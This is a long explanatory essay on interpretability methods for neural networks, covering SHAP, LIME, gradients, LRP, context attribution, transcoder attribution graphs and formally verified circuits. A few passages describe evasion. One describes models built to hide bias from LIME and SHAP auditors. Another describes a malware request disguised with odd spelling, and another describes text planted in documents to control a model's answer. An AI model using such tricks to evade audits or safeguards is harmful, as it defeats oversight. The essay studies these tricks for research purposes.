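A developer could keep the large model and explain a simpler one that imitates it, called a surrogate. Refaeli and colleagues suggest a version of this in which the developer trains an ordinary network, detects which of its features interact, and fits an additive model with those interactions. In their experiments, the additive model was nearly as accurate as the original. If it is accurate enough, the developer can use it to make the actual decisions, and the proofs then apply to the model in use.

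If the original model still makes the decisions, a proof about the surrogate guarantees nothing about them. *FAME* makes this point about earlier programs that computed formal explanations from surrogates. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that simple surrogates lead users to wrong conclusions, especially when it is unclear where they match the original model. Similar accuracy does not ensure agreement, because two models that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on up to 10% of cases.

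A proof about the surrogate carries over to the original model if the gap between their scores is limited. Suppose the scores differ by at most 0.5 for every input in the region, and a score above zero means "yes". If the surrogate's score provably stays above 0.8, the original's stays above 0.3, so its answer is also "yes". But comparing the models on test data can't establish that this limit holds for every input. Proving it means verifying the original network together with the surrogate, which brings back the difficulty the surrogate was meant to avoid.

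Bound propagation avoids this problem by building the simpler formula from the original network's weights. For example, the gap between FAME's linear formulas and the network can make an explanation longer but cannot make it wrong.

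## What do attribution scores show about large models?

Attribution scores are a rough guide to which parts of an input matter to a large model, but they come with no guarantee. Computing them requires only the model's gradients or repeated runs, so they work on models far too large for any solver. In recent tests the scores usually beat random scores, but the best method depended on the model and the test. Attribution scores also depend on choices that an exact explanation does not need, such as what counts as a blank input.

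### Scores from repeated runs

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016, two years before Anchors. For a text or picture, LIME hides random words or segments to create samples, runs the model once on each sample, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the scores. They vary with the random choice of samples, as they did in Dethise and Canini's tests.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the n features and the payoff is the model's output. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others vary. The score of feature i is

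φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. This is the average change in v when feature i joins the others, over all orders in which the features could join. The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output. An exact calculation needs v for all 2ⁿ sets, about a billion for 30 features, and each v is itself an average over many runs. The SHAP software therefore usually estimates the scores from samples.

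### Scores from gradients

The gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input value changes slightly. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give it for all input values at once. In a ReLU network, the gradient of a class score consists of exactly the weights in the linear formula that applies at the current input. These weights can therefore be computed quickly even for a very large ReLU network, but the gradient doesn't show how far the input can change before a different formula applies.

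It can also miss an important input if the output happens to be flat at that point. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, such as a black picture, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

These scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over steps. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) used 16 steps for language models, which means 16 forward and 16 backward passes.

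Grad-CAM dates from the same period and was designed for convolutional image classifiers. It takes coarse maps Aᵏ of the picture, often 7 by 7, from a late layer. Each map's weight αₖ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the map's values, averaged over the map. The result is max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ), enlarged to the size of the picture.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, timed 13 methods on eight image classifiers, including these:

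| Method | Model runs | Average time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | one forward and one backward pass | 0.03 s |
| GradientSHAP (estimates SHAP from gradients) | one of each per random sample | 0.03 s |
| Integrated gradients | one of each per step | 0.48 s |
| LIME | one forward pass per altered picture | 1.5 s |
| Occlusion (covers one patch at a time) | one forward pass per patch position | 11.0 s |

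Even the slowest is fast compared with the seven hours that a standard guaranteed explanation of CNN-7 took, and those pictures were much smaller.

### How the scores depend on the comparison

The function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − max(0, x₁ − x₂) from the earlier sections outputs 0.2 at (0.9, 0.6), where its exact local weights are 0 and 2. Integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) instead averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Only the second ReLU is on along the first two thirds of this path, and the gradient is (−1, 1). Both are on along the last third, and the gradient is (0, 2). The average gradient is therefore (−2/3, 4/3), and multiplying its components by 0.9 and 0.6 gives scores of −0.6 and 0.8.

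Other baselines give other scores:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.69 | −0.49 |

Each row correctly divides up the difference between the output at (0.9, 0.6) and the output at that row's baseline. But whether x₁ appears to raise or lower the output depends on which baseline is used. An empty buffer is a natural baseline for a video player, but for a photograph, a black image, a grey image and a blurred copy are all defensible.

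The sampling range has a similar effect on LIME and SHAP. LIME's linear formula has weights of 0 and 1 when it is fitted to points spread evenly over the unit square, but the correct weights of 0 and 2 when the points stay within 0.1 of (0.9, 0.6). The SHAP scores are 0.05 and 0.15 if both inputs vary evenly from 0 to 1, but 0.04 and −0.26 if they vary from 0.5 to 1. The score of x₂ turns negative because the average output over the smaller range, 0.42, is above the actual output.

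### Relevance propagation through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from 2015, starts with the output score and passes it back through the network. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit's total of 4, they receive three quarters and one quarter of that unit's relevance, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

Attention needs extra rules because it uses softmax and multiplies numbers that both vary with the input. AttnLRP, a 2024 version of LRP, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors and replaces softmax with a linear approximation at the current scores. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes how to apply these rules in a single modified backward pass.

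*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting a product's score equally between its two factors can give different scores for the same function. Take x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If a network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, the three inputs get scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out, which removes one input at a time and records the change in output, gives each input 24 in both networks, but it needs a separate run for each input.

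You and colleagues also tested a simpler variant, CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants. Which variant is more faithful depends on the test. CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did on the language model BERT, but AttnLRP does better on the deletion and insertion tests described below. The rules also have to match the architecture. Nishankar and colleagues could apply AttnLRP to only one of their seven transformer-based models because the published software has no rules for the forms of attention in the other six.

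### Which passage led to an answer

Chatbots often answer questions from documents placed in the prompt. Context attribution scores each passage or sentence by its influence on the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) computes these scores much as LIME does. It removes random sets of sentences, records the probability of the original answer each time, and fits a linear formula in which most weights are zero. An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so the method needs few runs. In one example it used 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have needed 98.

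The method can also treat a whole statement in the answer as a single output, which avoids a separate explanation for every token, but the score still refers to that exact wording.

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the prompt affects the answer both directly and through that reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces scores back through the reasoning steps. On two datasets, this did better than scoring the prompt directly in all 40 comparisons with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, by 11% on average.

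These scores measure what happens when text is removed, which is not the same as where a claim came from. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether they can separate claims that a model took from the passages from claims it produced from memory. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random claim of one kind above a random claim of the other, so guessing scores 0.5:

| Method | AUROC |
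|---|---|
| ContextCite, 64 removals, one model | 0.507 |
| Removing one passage at a time, six models | 0.541 to 0.667 |
| Removing all passages, six models | 0.619 to 0.751 |

The ContextCite figure has a wide margin of error (0.41 to 0.61). The scores are probably low because removing a passage hardly changes the answer if another passage states the same fact or the model learned it in training. Reading the answer doesn't show whether the model used a document either. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that when a document overlaps with the training data, a model can produce a matching answer entirely from memory.

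### Tests that remove or restore features

A deletion test removes features from the highest score to the lowest and records how fast the model's output falls. An insertion test starts with a blank input and adds the features in the same order. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test.

The difficulty is choosing a replacement for a removed pixel. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 pictures. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed substantially depending on whether the replacement was zero, an average, noise or something else.

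They prove that this happens even for linear models. Suppose the output is 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is (0.1, 0.9). Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 0.3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 0.9, so x₂ seems more important. But the same amount of noise changes the output three times as much when added to x₁ as when added to x₂. Methods that multiply the weight by the input therefore do better when the test sets inputs to zero, while methods that use the weight alone do better when it adds noise.

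Insertion rankings were more stable across 11 replacements, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because methods get 80% of their insertion score while the picture is still very unlike the images the network was trained on.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives two conditions for attribution scores. The scores should predict the effects of certain changes to the input, and the model should have been trained to handle those changes. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe only tiny changes. Methods that hide parts of the input fail the second unless the model was trained on partly hidden inputs.

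### Results on vision transformers

Attribution scores for vision transformers rank the parts of a picture better than a random order does. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) removed the 196 patches of each picture one by one, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and subtracted the average output of the most-important-first run from that of the other. A random order would give about zero. On ImageNet, the difference was 0.27 for attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, 0.34 for LRP and 0.38 for the paper's own method. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), attribution maps beat a random order on an insertion test by 0.20 and 0.32 for two versions of a vision transformer, averaged over 2,000 pictures. Both tests replaced missing parts with zeros, so the figures could change with another replacement.

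Nishankar and colleagues used a different test, which changes random sets of 224 pixels and measures how well the sum of their scores predicts the change in output. Across all methods and models, the average correlation was between −0.07 and 0.09, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant. But 224 pixels are less than half a percent of the picture, so the changes in output may have been too small for the test to show whether the scores are accurate.

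They also measured how much of each map lay inside the outline of the object. A random map would have 18% there, and none of the six methods they tested exceeded 60% on any model. Grad-CAM had 58% on ResNet-50 but only 27% on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a simplified form of attention. A method that works well on one architecture can thus fail on another. (A low figure isn't always a fault in the method. If a network recognises deer by the forest, a faithful map should highlight the forest.)

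### Results on language models

Huang and Chan tested eight methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with five datasets. Their test keeps each word with a probability that depends on its attribution score. An earlier version of the test favored methods with higher average scores only because it kept more words for them. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and reached 0.132, compared with about 18 words and 0.089 for integrated gradients. Huang and Chan therefore rescaled the scores so that every method keeps the same share of words on average.

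With this correction, keeping the high-scoring words preserved the output better than random scores did, for all eight methods on both models. The averages were 0.46 to 0.51 on one model, compared with 0.43 for random scores, and 0.42 to 0.47 on the other, compared with 0.37. Removing the high-scoring words gave weaker results. Three methods did worse than random scores on one model, and two on the other.

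Most methods beat random scores only when more than half the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the top words in the wrong order. Either way, a display that highlights only the five highest-scoring words in a long prompt could easily mislead.

### Random weights and models built to deceive

Another check replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. This erases what the network learned, so its attribution maps should change. According to Picard and colleagues, the original version of this check exposed methods whose maps depended only on the picture. Such a map can still look convincing, for example if it traces a dog's outline.

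Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, found something similar with attention weights in language models. After they shuffled the token embeddings, the attention maps still appeared to show relations between words. This is a good reason not to read raw attention as an explanation, though they did not test attribution scores.

Some models, such as the COMPAS network that Dethise and Canini explained exactly, are also built to fool LIME and SHAP. For example, a lender could combine a biased model, a harmless one and a detector that recognises artificial applications. LIME and SHAP change features separately, so they may create an application from a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The detector sends such applications to the harmless model and real ones to the biased model, so the scores can hide the bias.

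This matters most when an auditor examines a model whose owner has something to hide. A developer debugging their own model has no reason to manipulate the scores this way, but the same unrealistic samples can distort the scores by accident.

### The objection from exact methods

Marques-Silva objects that popular explanation methods do not guarantee rigour, and with SHAP the problem goes beyond sampling error. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is 1.5 when x₂ = 1 and −0.5 when x₂ = 0. At the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output, and x₂ is irrelevant, meaning it appears in no minimal explanation.

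The average outputs that SHAP uses are:

| Features fixed at 1 | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.75 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 1.25 |
| both | 1 |

Fixing x₁ first raises the average by 0.25, and fixing it second lowers the average by 0.25, so its score is 0. The changes for x₂ are 0.5 and 0, so its score is 0.25. SHAP therefore ranks the irrelevant feature, x₂, above the relevant one, x₁. These scores are exact, so more samples would not change the ranking.

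*The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) traces the problem to averages that include regions irrelevant to the prediction, which here are the inputs with x₁ = 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for functions with any number of true-or-false inputs.

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but set v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, x₁ then scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. For complex models, their program checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, so it also provides no proof.

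Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on 11 datasets. They measured the overlap between the top five features, where 1 means the same ranking. The average overlap ranged from 0 for MNIST digits to 0.84 for a small dataset about iris flowers. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the iris data. The MNIST result is also weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because two methods could choose neighbouring pixels in the same stroke and still have no overlap.

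One defence of SHAP, quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, is that it has contributed to discoveries in science, engineering and business. They answer that popularity can't establish rigour and that researchers should reassess the main conclusions based on SHAP. They are right about popularity, but a discovery confirmed by other experiments doesn't depend on SHAP being rigorous.

A better reply is that SHAP measures a feature's effect on the average output. In the example, fixing x₂ at 1 raises that average from 0.75 to 1.25. The score misleads only a reader who takes it to show what settled this prediction. It is also unclear how often trained models produce such misrankings, since the clearest examples are artificial, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves open how common the affected functions are. Formal relevance also has a weakness, because it only sorts features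 into relevant and irrelevant. Thousands of pixels in a photograph might be relevant, and the user would still not know which matter most.

Even given these replies, I would not accept SHAP scores as proof that a lender ignored race, because the feature that decided a case can have a low score.

### Debugging and screening

Attribution scores are more useful when someone can check what they suggest. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) lists debugging among the main uses of explanations, especially for finding models that rely on accidental patterns in their training data. If the attribution maps for one class keep highlighting the background, a developer can test the network on pictures with a different background, and loses only a little time if the lead is false. But maps that look sensible don't rule out a fault, because the method may have missed it.

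Context attribution can help in the same way. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used its scores to keep only the sentences most relevant to a question, then ran the model again, which improved its answers on several benchmarks. They also used the scores to find text that an attacker had planted in a document to control the answer. In both cases the scores only have to narrow down where to look, and a person or a second run of the model can check the result.

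## What can be learned from a large model's internal features and circuits?

Researchers can find interpretable parts inside large models and trace how some of them lead to an output, but these explanations are incomplete and usually cover one prompt at a time. In this field, called mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for better units of explanation than pixels, tokens or single neurons, and study how these units combine into circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour. For language models, a circuit is a hypothesis that researchers test by changing the model's internal values. So far, researchers have produced circuits with proofs only for small image networks.

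### From neurons to features

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, so nobody can tell from its firing alone which of the two is in the picture.

The usual explanation has been superposition. A network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simple example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Neuron 1 alone could mean "cat" or "chair", and the neuron active with it determines which. A hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs, so they can represent far more than a hundred concepts, as long as only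 a few occur at once.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations x of one layer (the outputs of its neurons) from a long list of features, only a few of which should be active at a time. In its basic form, the feature activations a and the reconstruction x̂ are

a = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d a + b_d,

and training minimises

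‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises active features. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature and must have length 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking a and enlarging W_d.

In the example, a cat produces the activations (1, 1, 0). With one feature per neuron, rebuilding them takes two feature activations of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points along (1, 1, 0) needs an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of only 1.41λ, so training favours the single feature. A person or another model then labels it "cat" after looking at the inputs that activate it.

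A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's state but not how the network computes the next one. A transcoder instead learns to predict the output of a transformer's feed-forward network from its input, so its features can take that network's place. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. If y is the true output of a layer's feed-forward network and ŷ the prediction, training minimises

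Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ),

where the first sum covers all layers and the second all features, dᵢ is everything that feature i writes, and c is a constant. Tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million, with 235 active. Training a transcoder takes a lot of computing power. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor for the nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2.

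### One attribution graph, step by step

Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". To explain this, Ameisen and colleagues first swap all the feed-forward networks for transcoder features and leave attention as it is. They call the result the replacement model. It picks the same next token as the original in about half of their test cases. (The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.)

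A model that is wrong half the time can't reliably explain the original's answers. Researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, which adds an error term to make up for whatever the transcoder missed. If a true value is 5 and the features account for 4.4, the error term is 0.6. They also freeze the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalisation at their values from the original run. The local model's output then matches the original's exactly on that prompt, but this is no evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would ensure a match however bad the transcoder was.

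The attribution graph is a diagram of the local model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens. The arrow from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t),

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w(s→t) combines all the linear steps between the two. The arrows that lead into a feature add up to its total input.

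Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program has to prune the graph. It makes all weights positive and scales the arrows into each node to add up to 1. If the matrix A holds these scaled weights, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of each node on every other, over paths of one step, two steps and so on. The program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then drops the weakest arrows. For another acronym, this left 55 nodes.

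The researchers then group features that play the same role. For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but they can be grouped because only the word's first letter matters here. The finished diagram has three main paths. They start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions, and end at the output "DAG".

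The last step is to test the diagram with an intervention, which changes activations inside the original model as it runs. Ameisen and colleagues multiplied all the features in one group by −1 and measured the effect on the others. Doing this to the features for "Digital" or for "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA", as expected from the diagram.

An addition problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a stricter test. For 36 + 59, the graph has separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit. Reversing the features for the final 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if both last digits were 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 in 59 should then have given 92, as if both were 6, but the model answered 91. So the graph correctly predicted that the last digit would change and the tens digit would not, but it was less reliable about the new digit.

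These tests are also fairly easy to pass. They usually change a whole group of features at once and keep the attention weights frozen, and Ameisen and colleagues typically chose the layers where the intervention had the largest effect.

### An account of one prompt, not of a region

If we fix which units are active in a ReLU network, the network reduces to a single linear formula. Similarly, if we fix a transformer's attention weights, normalization divisors and set of active features, every value in the attribution graph is a simple sum.

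This similarity holds only for a fixed input. A ReLU network's formula stays exact throughout a linear region, but a transformer's attention weights vary continuously with the input, so a formula that freezes them generally has no such region. The error terms are also specific to one prompt.

The earlier attention example with two numbers shows the error that freezing causes. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the first token has a weight of 0.622 and the output is 0.811. If we freeze that weight, the output becomes 0.622 + 0.378x₂. This is correct at x₂ = 0.5, but at x₂ = 0 it gives 0.622 instead of 0.731. Even for a tiny change from x₂ = 0.5, the frozen slope of 0.378 is wrong. The true slope there is 0.260, because x₂ also affects the attention weight. Ameisen and colleagues compare their local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near a chosen point. The comparison is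 too generous, since a Taylor approximation would at least have the right slope.

An attribution graph is therefore an exact calculation for one run of the model, and it proves nothing about a prompt that differs by even one word. A description that covered all prompts would need weights between features that stay the same from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues can compute such weights, but many of the largest have no effect because they connect features that are never active together. They found a readable pattern when they looked only at features involved in adding two numbers below 100, but found the connections hard to understand in most other areas.

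### How much the graphs leave out

The transcoders miss part of what the feed-forward networks compute. Their average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These errors matter more in a graph, because a path that reaches an error term can't be traced back any further. In one example graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced to the prompt and 39% to error terms. With ordinary transcoders, which write to only one layer, 37% could be traced to the prompt.

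The graph's predictions about the original model are good at short range. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both the local model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). The differences grew considerably over more layers, especially in the size of the effects.

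Some graphs leave out the most interesting step, which is how the model selects the relevant earlier token. This happens in the attention weights, which the method freezes. For example, after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it followed "Aunt" the first time. Graphs for multiple-choice questions have the same problem. They link the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but don't show how the model recognised that option as correct.

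A graph can also fail because the input is unusual. When a request to write malware was disguised with odd spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms. The researchers could see that features related to refusal were active, but they couldn't trace what had activated them. The graphs also include only active features by default, so they miss cases in which the model answers because something has switched off a "can't answer" feature.

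Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the method, reports that only about 25% of prompts yield a satisfying insight. That is enough for exploring a model, but an auditor who needs an explanation of one particular decision would usually not get one. Even a successful graph takes considerable time to read. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) and *ADAG* (2026) try to group its nodes automatically, and *ADAG* also writes the descriptions.

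Researchers have extended the method to models that handle pictures. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma 3, using transcoders trained for the four-billion-parameter version, and relies on human experts to extract the final circuit from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in many steps. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one step, which is only a small part of how the model generates a whole picture.

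### The case for going back to neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. He had helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous, and now thinks it responds to a V shape that a cat's face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay later that month to make clear that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

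His main result for vision is about the last layer of InceptionV1, where he and others could interpret almost none of the neurons when they first studied it. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, he finds 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. This is good evidence that architecture affects how interpretable neurons are, but it doesn't make the original network's neurons easier to interpret.

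Cammarata examined the neurons of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and calls each a pole. In his preliminary estimate, about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. He now estimates, from a random sample of 500, that about 70% have one main meaning. Part of this increase may come from a change in what counts as success, and *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, warns against treating the jump from 1.7% to the 90% for Qwen as a like-for-like improvement. If the 70% estimate is right, about 92,000 neurons in GPT-2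 XL still have no single main meaning.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step follows clearly from the last, but someone who knew only the label "iy" would not expect the neuron to fire on the full phrase.

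Checking whether a label predicts what the neuron does is a better test than checking whether it sounds coherent. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) test descriptions this way, for example by using them to predict when a neuron will fire. They conclude that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable.

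Nanda's other objection is that a list of neurons with their meanings would not rule out harmful combinations even if every label were accurate. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless by itself but harmful in combination with another neuron. Similarly, pixels that are irrelevant one by one can change a prediction together.

### Criticisms and replies

The features a transcoder or sparse autoencoder finds depend on how it was trained. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had even more specialised features. So the model may have no single feature for "during", only a set of narrower features whose scope depends on the size of the transcoder.

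Intervention experiments address part of this criticism. If changing a feature inside the original model changes the output as predicted, the feature corresponds to something the model uses, even if another training run would have produced a different set of features. But this doesn't make the features the only correct description, or even the best one. A cross-layer transcoder can also simplify the model's steps. In one example, a chain of seven features for Copenhagen became a few features in the first layer. The result is easier to read, but if the original model repeats that step across many layers, the graph omits the repetition.

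A second criticism is that simpler methods often work as well. One such method, the linear probe, takes examples with and without some property, such as lying, and finds a direction in the activations that separates them. According to Astral Codex Ten, feature maps have generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection. The best reply is that a feature map may reveal something no one thought to look for, which a probe cannot do. That is a reason to use feature maps to explore a model, but not to prefer them when the target is already known.

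Readable explanations can also appear where there is little to explain. Abdelhalim and colleagues trained a program to predict properties of words, such as "has fur", from a language model's embeddings. On one dataset it scored 0.25, where the method's maximum possible score was 0.27. After they shuffled the properties, it still scored 0.10 out of a possible 0.13. They describe the two performances as nearly the same, which is true relative to each maximum but not of the raw scores. Part of the original score therefore came from the structure of the dataset rather than from information about words in the embeddings.

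The kind of control they used is also important for sparse autoencoders, although their experiment did not involve any. A convincing label for a feature is weak evidence if random directions in the network get equally convincing labels. Tigges and colleagues compare against random directions for this reason.

The hardest problem is that nobody has a list of the correct features and circuits for a language model. Addition comes closest to having one, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and record exactly when each feature is active. Even there, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled some features when they relied on ordinary text. They labelled one "the sum ends in 5", but it responds specifically to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They expect labels to be less reliable for subjects such as refusals, where no such check is possible.

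The leading teams have adjusted their aims. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that his team now starts from safety problems in current models and judges its methods on tasks with measurable results. Anthropic's team still uses features, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool. But its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concedes that the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves", and presents a tool that turns activations directly into text. This avoids the work of reading a graph, but the text also has to be checked against the model.

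### Circuits with formal guarantees

For small image networks, a verifier can prove that a circuit behaves like the whole network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a circuit C as a part of the network G and set everything outside C to fixed values, such as zero. The circuit is robust in a region Z of inputs if

for every z in Z: ‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ,

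where f_C and f_G are the scores from the circuit and from the whole network. To check this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit at a shared input. The difference between the two outputs is then an ordinary property that the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN can try to prove.

Their basic algorithm is the deletion algorithm, applied to the network's components instead of its input features, with a proof of this condition at each step. The usual approach tests the condition only on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues compared the two on 100 circuits per dataset, using neurons as components for MNIST and convolutional filters for the rest:

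| Data | Size, by sampling | Robust | Time | Size, by proof | Robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 100% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft camera) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 100% | 180 s |

The 100% is expected, because the algorithm removes a component only when it has a proof. The more useful results are that most circuits found by sampling fail somewhere in the region, and that robust circuits need only 2% to 26% more components. The algorithm takes up to about 50 minutes per circuit, while sampling takes a fraction of a second.

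The fixed values outside the circuit are a somewhat arbitrary choice, like the baseline in integrated gradients. Hadad and colleagues therefore offer a second guarantee, which requires the circuit to match the network for any values the components outside it could take on inputs in the region. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found by fixing the outside values at zeros or averages met this requirement.

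One pass of the deletion algorithm is enough to guarantee minimality for input features, but it may not be for circuits, because removing a second component can undo the effect of removing the first. Suppose a network adds up three components that output x₂, x₁ and −x₁, giving a total of x₂. Removing either of the last two changes the total, so each seems necessary, yet removing both leaves the total unchanged. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if a circuit must satisfy both guarantees at once, provided the second guarantee covers at least the same inputs as the first and any mixture of the allowed internal values is also allowed. Under these conditions, one pass produces a circuit from which no group of components can be removed.

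The proof covers only how closely the circuit's output matches the network's. A person still has to work out what each filter detects, and a circuit of 19 filters may be no easier to understand than a set of pixels. *WASD* (2026) looks for neurons that act as sufficient conditions for a language model's output. Those neurons would be a natural next target for such proofs, but a verifier would have to trace their effect through every later attention layer. The proofs for GPT-2 described earlier reached only the second of its 12 layers.

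## Can a language model's own account of its reasoning serve as an explanation?

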